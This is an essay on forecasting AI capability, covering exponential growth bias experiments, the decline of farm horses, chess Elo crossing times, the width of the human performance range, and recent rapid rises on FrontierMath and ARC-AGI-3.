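These experiments tested narrow skills, and the models in the last two studies were tiny compared with GPT-5 or Claude. METR's time horizon combines tasks that require many skills, so sudden gains at different times can add up to a smooth trend. A job that depends on one missing skill could still change abruptly. Anyone who measures partial success can see a jump caused by scoring in advance, but a real jump may come without warning.

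"Mirage" is also a misleading word for pass-or-fail results when the user needs the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that almost runs is often useless. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best way to score depends on what people want. The model's skill may grow smoothly while its usefulness stays near zero and then rises steeply.

### Experiments on exponential growth bias

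Psychologists have studied the third cause since the 1970s. In an experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), participants saw the early part of a series that grew about 2.7-fold a year and estimated its value in the tenth year. Exponential extrapolation gives about 22,000, but 90 percent of participants estimated less than half that.

Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that people extended exponential series at a constant growth rate, but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. If a series grows 2.7-fold at each step, someone using a fifth of the exponent would predict growth of only about 1.2-fold. Showing people more of the series did not improve their predictions.

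These participants' low answers may have been sensible. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out that most real exponential growth eventually meets a limit, so a logistic curve may be a better guide in the long run. Someone who expects a trend to slow down will give a lower answer even if they understand exponential growth.

That defence does not work for estimates of past growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of Covid cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the average guesses formed almost a straight line. Participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%.

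Two simple interventions reduced the error. In a second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were closer to the real curve but still did not match it.

In a third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days later. Those who worked towards the answer in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered straight away. Both groups had the same information about the virus, but the steps made participants carry out the doublings, which Kucharski also recommends.

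The way researchers describe growth also matters. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele described an outbreak that starts with 974 cases and grows for 30 days. They gave one group the daily growth rate and another the equivalent doubling time.

| Growth | Description | Share of participants who showed the bias | Median estimate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
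| Slower | Doubles every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Faster | 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Faster | Doubles every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

When growth was faster, telling people the doubling time raised their median estimate 17-fold, but that was still only about a quarter of the correct answer. METR already reports its trend as a doubling time, so its readers have the more helpful description, though they may still get the answer wrong.

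Logarithmic charts also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), participants who extended epidemic curves underestimated growth most on linear scales, while some of their predictions on logarithmic scales were close to the target. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the points were noisy. METR's points are noisy too, which is another reason to plot them on a logarithmic scale.

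Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), found that people did considerably better with a series that shrinks than with one that grows. A suitable series for AI would be Ord's failure rate, which falls from about 1.2% a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.1% for Opus 4.6.

None of these experiments was about AI. They make it plausible that people underestimate a trend like METR's, but they do not show that this explains why AI experts have underestimated benchmark results. Someone who judges AI only by whether it can do their own work never sees an exponential series, so pass-or-fail results probably matter more for them than misjudging how fast doublings add up.

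### When flat results stay flat

An AI system that tries to predict lottery numbers will do no better than chance, this year or in ten years. Flat performance can come before a steep rise, but it can also mean that the task is impossible or that the current approach will never work.

A tester who sees a model fail every attempt at a task often cannot tell whether its successors are a few years from succeeding or will never succeed. If GPT-4's chance of completing an eight-hour task was 1.4%, as METR's curve implies, it would succeed about once in 70 attempts. Under Ord's formula, the chance is less than one in 10^41, so no feasible number of attempts would be likely to produce a success.

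The experiments with small models include cases of both kinds. Zhao and colleagues widened models while keeping them one layer deep. These models added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly, but none could add longer ones, however wide they were, while deeper models could. A chart of the one-layer models' scores on longer numbers would have stayed flat forever, because the researchers were increasing width when the task needed depth. In Baherwani and colleagues' study, some of the smallest models finished training without learning a skill that all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned.

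Erdil accepts that a trend line is of little use for tasks that AI cannot yet do. He looks instead at how hard the task must be, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He estimates that the brain needs about 10^24 operations to learn what an adult knows by age 30, and AI developers had passed that amount of training compute about two years before he wrote. He thinks they lack learning algorithms as good as the brain's. He gives at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

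That figure depends on a guess about how much computing it will take to find such algorithms, and he spreads that guess evenly over at least 15 orders of magnitude. The brain is good evidence that a machine could do the tasks people do, and it rules out the comparison with the lottery. It is much weaker evidence about whether today's methods will produce such a machine, or when.

Scores on shorter versions of the same work are a better guide to the near future than scores on long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely completed eight-hour tasks, but it completed about half of the one-hour tasks, and earlier models had already improved on tasks of a few minutes. Steady progress would produce low scores on long tasks at that stage. If scores on the short tasks had also been flat, there would have been no reason to expect improvement on the long ones.

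This inference assumes that a long task requires only the abilities its parts require. Ord's formula includes this assumption because it treats a 60-minute task as equivalent to six 10-minute ones. A month-long project might also require an agent to remember what it learned in the first week, or to notice in the third that the original plan was wrong. If models cannot do such things, they could keep getting better at every part of the project and still fail to complete it.

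## How quickly AI has passed from below to above human level

Machines overtook their living competitors in some areas long ago, so we can see how sudden the change was. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, makes the strongest claim of suddenness in "Horses", a short essay from December 2025. He writes that steam engines appeared around 1700 and that engines then improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries. For most of that time, this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

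Jones's next example is chess, where computers improved by about 50 rating points a year from 1985. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

His last example is his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Claude became good enough to answer some of them that December, and within six months the staff were getting 80% fewer questions. By then Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

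Jones concludes that progress can be steady even when equality comes suddenly. The history of horses and chess only partly supports him, because both changes took longer than he says.

### Horses on farms and in cities

The US Department of Agriculture counted horses and mules together. The table uses the totals from Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Average yearly loss since the row above | Average yearly fall, in percent |
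|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 million | – | – |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 660,000 | 2.9% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 460,000 | 2.7% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 670,000 | 6.0% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 550,000 | 10.0% |

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 59% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%. It peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), and was about 3 million in 1960, so a fall of roughly 90% took four decades. The decline was also fairly linear. Farms lost around half a million animals a year throughout, and the annual percentage loss rose mainly because fewer animals were left.

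Horses in cities and mines fit Jones's description much better. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920, and then by more than four fifths, to 380,000, by 1925.

Horses had also been affected somewhat before that. The LessWrong essay *learning more from horse employment history* describes how the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily horse-drawn coaches on the route from 29 to one between 1830 and 1833. But the railways also needed horses to carry people and goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses were replaced suddenly on the Liverpool route, even though their number grew in the country as a whole.

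### A threshold of capability or of cost?

If engines improved steadily, the obvious explanation for the later collapse is that engines could eventually do everything a horse could. Olmstead and Rhode's history of the tractor supports this. The first petrol tractors were enormous, and could plough and harrow but not weed between rows of growing crops. The first tractor that could, the Farmall, went on sale in 1924. General-purpose tractors of this kind made up 38% of tractor sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, let tractors take over hauling and move between distant fields.

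Yet in 1940, sixteen years after the Farmall, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Manuelli and Seshadri (2003), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that using more tractors would not have been profitable. Tractors cost about as much in 1920 as in the 1940s, so their price alone doesn't explain why farmers waited. But farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses takes more labour than using a tractor, so rising wages made horses much more expensive by comparison.

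Manuelli and Seshadri built a model of farmers who choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, land and labour each year. Given actual wages and prices, and estimates of how tractor quality improved, its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the number of tractors and 0.98 with the number of horses. Any two series that rise or fall for fifty years will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. Better evidence is that the model failed to match important parts of the record when they held wages at their 1910 level instead of using actual wages.

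Farm horses disappeared partly because tractors could do more and partly because labour cost more. At Jones's rate of 20% a decade, engines improved by 44% between 1930 and 1950, while farm wages doubled in the 1940s alone. Even a forecaster who had extrapolated the engine trend perfectly would also have needed to forecast wages to predict the horses' decline.

The number of horses also changed more slowly than farmers' decisions did. Many farmers who already owned healthy horses kept them for light work after buying a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode treat the change as the replacement of old equipment, and conclude that farmers switched far more rapidly than historians had thought. This helps Jones's argument, because farmers choosing between a new horse and a new tractor may have quickly come to prefer the tractor, even though the horses took decades to disappear.

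The same question about cost applies to Jones's own job, since he writes that Claude costs a thousandth of what he does. New colleagues might ask Claude because it answers at once and takes up nobody's time, even if Jones would give a better answer. His figures show whom people asked, which is weaker evidence of who gave better answers. The rise from 4,000 questions to 30,000 also suggests that people asked many questions they would not have bothered a colleague with.

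AI may cross a cost threshold soon after a capability threshold, since a company can copy a model onto more chips without waiting for old equipment to wear out. But the two thresholds are separate, and METR's trend is evidence only about capability.

### Jones's chess figures

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a program is rated d points above a human, its expected score per game is

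expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, so equal players each have an expected score of 50%. A program's expected score is 10% when it is rated 400 × log10(9), or 382, points below its opponent, and 90% when it is rated 382 points above. Going from 10% to 90% takes a gain of 763 rating points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year.

At that rate, a program would gain 500 points in ten years, which would raise an expected score of 10% to 66%. Jones's version would require 76 points a year. The gap is larger if "win 90% of their games" means outright wins, because draws would push the grandmaster's expected score above 90%.

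Jones is right about the speed. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other. The best program had 2,902 points in 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020, a gain of 47 points a year. Progress was also regular. The group's *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, worth about four years of ordinary progress. It came in 2008, when a much stronger program appeared and the association also moved to faster computers.

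But his dates look too late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though on special hardware. If the Swedish ratings are extended back from 2006 at 50 points a year, the expected score of a grandmaster rated 2,500 against programs fell from 90% to 10% between about 1990 and 2006. This assumes that ratings for programs and humans are comparable, which is uncertain when programs play only each other.

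Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the steady rise in the program's rating is another example of exponential growth that looks linear. Each 120-point gain doubles the odds (the program's expected score divided by its opponent's). At 50 points a year, the odds double every 2.4 years. The Elo formula for expected score has the same shape as METR's success curve, with an opponent in place of a task.

### Why the width of the human range matters

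Chess programs took fifteen years to pass one grandmaster. The human range runs from a beginner, at about 800 rating points, to the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. That range is 2,082 points wide, nearly three times the 763 points in Jones's example.

If AI improves at a steady speed on some scale, then

crossing time = width of the human range / speed of progress

with both measured on the same scale. At 50 points a year, crossing the human range in chess takes 42 years. AI Impacts puts the actual time at about 49 years, from 1957, when a program first played at beginner level, to 2006.

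Someone may expect AI to pass humans quickly because they think AI improves fast, or because they think humans differ little in ability. The formula separates these two reasons, which people often confuse. The trend in AI's abilities is evidence only for the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He thinks the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a line that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, though people tend to place them at opposite ends. All healthy human brains share one design and differ little in size, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is about a third as large. Nick Bostrom uses the same picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). On this view, AI could take decades to reach the village idiot's level but very little time to get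 from there to Einstein's.

The argument is persuasive about brains, but AI has to pass people's performance, and two people with very similar brains can perform very differently. In a chess game between Carlsen at his peak and a beginner, the Elo formula puts the odds at about 160,000 to one in Carlsen's favor.

### Measured crossing times

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. Its estimate for English draughts is over 30 years (AI Impacts, 2020). The table also covers chess, Go, StarCraft (a computer strategy game) and ImageNet (a test of naming what is in a photograph). The last three cases come from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

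| Task | AI at beginner level | AI at the top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The starting dates are poorly supported. The chess date comes from a chart in a 1999 book that gives no source, and the StarCraft date comes from private conversations with people who write programs for the game. StarCraft's end date marks a win over a strong professional, not necessarily the best player in the world. Even if these dates are off by a few years, AI's passage from below to above human level in the board games would still not be fast.

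AI passed through the human range on ImageNet quickly partly because that range is so narrow. Five people who tried the test informally had a median accuracy of 81%, which AI Impacts took as beginner level. The top score, 94.9%, came from a single researcher who had practised. Nobody spends a lifetime getting better at labelling photographs, so nobody knows how well someone who did would score. If a few hundred people had trained for years, AI might have needed longer to pass the best of them.

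Katja Grace, who worked on these estimates, had already argued in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) that AI tends to move through the range of human skill slowly. Chess programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players, and backgammon programs spent about two. Machine translation and self-driving also seemed to be progressing gradually. She found few cases in which AI had gone from below human level to above it within years, and the clearest were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

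She also looked for reasons why more general AI might differ. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. Grace made a deliberately rough estimate of the gain from doubling brain size. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so a doubling would correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points.

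At 300 points per doubling, AI would need seven doublings of computing power to cross the human range in chess. At 30 to 60 points, it would need 35 to 70. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, a little over two doublings. If ability rose with training compute at these rates, the crossing would take about three years at 300 points per doubling and 15 to 35 years at 30 to 60. Grace calls each of the correlations problematic, and her chess figure concerns the hardware a program plays on rather than the compute used to train it. The calculation therefore illustrates how much the crossing time depends on whether AI scales like brains or like old chess programs, and is not a forecast.

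A reader who commented on Grace's post thought that chess was the wrong test, because the best players are both talented and very highly trained. Practice may account for most of the 2,082 points, in which case people's general intelligence could still span a narrow range, as Yudkowsky suggested. But surgeons and engineers are highly trained too, so the objection is less relevant to predicting when AI will outperform them.

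The board games are also poor evidence about speed, because a slow crossing of the human range can end with very fast progress. Go programs took over 30 years to cross it, but they did not improve at a constant rate. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By October a new version was winning 89 out of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points. Chess programs would have needed seven years to gain that much.

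### Two steep rises in 2025 and 2026

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, contains the hardest ones, which are research-level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026).

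The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. A faulty answer key can lower a model's score, so the 5% may be too low. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, 5% on the whole set would be about 9% on the sound problems, and nearly all of the rise would remain.

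If the scores are treated as Elo expected scores, the rise equals about 1,150 points, or roughly 1,000 a year, which is twenty times the rate at which chess programs improved. That comparison overstates progress in mathematics, because a small gain in ability can raise the score a lot when all the problems in a test are about equally hard. Tier 4 contains only very hard problems, so it cannot be used to estimate how long AI takes to pass from below to above human level in mathematics as a whole.

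In 2020, GPT-3 could not reliably multiply two-digit numbers, which most schoolchildren learn to do. Language models took roughly six years to get from there to research-level problems. That estimate covers only questions with a definite answer and leaves out much of what mathematicians do, including choosing which problems are worth solving. Six years is still far shorter than the 49 years chess took, even though people differ at least as widely in mathematics as in chess.

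ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation with a human baseline, tests whether a player can explore small, game-like environments and work out the rules and the aim without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026).

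All three figures are directly comparable. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test). That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. So the rise was very fast either way, but whether AI was level with the human baseline after less than six months or still well short of it depended on software outside the model.

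Both rises are weaker evidence about AI in general than they seem, because the designers wanted tests that models at the time would fail. A test on which models already scored 60% would soon have been useless. The scores on each test therefore start near zero and end when models reach the top, however long models had been improving before the test existed. Chess ratings go back to programs that played like beginners, which is one reason AI seems to have passed human level so much more slowly in chess.

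Selecting problems that models fail also creates some apparent progress by chance. If a designer drops every problem that today's best model solves, another model of equal ability will solve a few of the rest. This can explain a rise of a few percentage points, but not one from 5% to 97.6%. A larger distortion is that people write more about benchmarks on which scores rose quickly than about those on which scores have stalled or rise by a few points a year.

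Still, the speed is hard to dismiss, since scores also rose quickly on GDPval, whose tasks come from people's ordinary work. Grace expected AI to take decades to pass from below to above human level, which now looks much too long for tasks where a program can check the answer.

### Many skills, crossing at different times

Grace also argued that general ability combines many skills, so if AI passes people in each one at a different time, its overall performance changes more gradually than its performance in any one skill. This holds however quickly AI passes people in each skill.

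Suppose a kind of work needs ten skills, and AI takes one year to go from beginner to top human level in each. If AI reaches beginner level in all ten at once, it reaches the top level in the work as a whole a year later. If it instead reaches beginner level in one more skill every two years, it takes 19 years to reach the top in all ten. Its average performance then rises gradually, though specialists in each skill still see a sudden change, each at a different time.

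AI cannot do the whole of a job that needs all ten skills until it has the last one, so for 18 years it can only help, and then it becomes able to replace the worker within a year. Gradual progress across an economy is therefore compatible with late, abrupt change in particular jobs.

The replacement of farm horses followed this pattern. Tractors took over ploughing first, then weeding between rows, then hauling. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor company assured farmers that some horses would always be needed for the light jobs. Four decades later, Csorba found horses and mules still doing those jobs. In 1956 they pulled the corn and cotton planters on about 12% of the land where such planters were used, but two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

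Language models may shorten the time between AI passing human level at one skill and at another. Separate programs passed the best humans at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017, and progress in one did little for the other, whereas each new version of a language model improves at many skills. Grace doubted in 2015 that a more general method would progress faster than narrow ones, but a general method can reduce the delay between skills even if each skill improves no faster.

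Some skills still lag behind others. METR's time horizons for operating a computer by sight, for example, are years behind those for software. Work that needs judgment or has to be done in the physical world may be even further behind. Jones notes that answering questions was only ever part of his job, so his six months are how long AI took to go from below to above human level at one skill, and we can't infer from them when it will do the same at the others.
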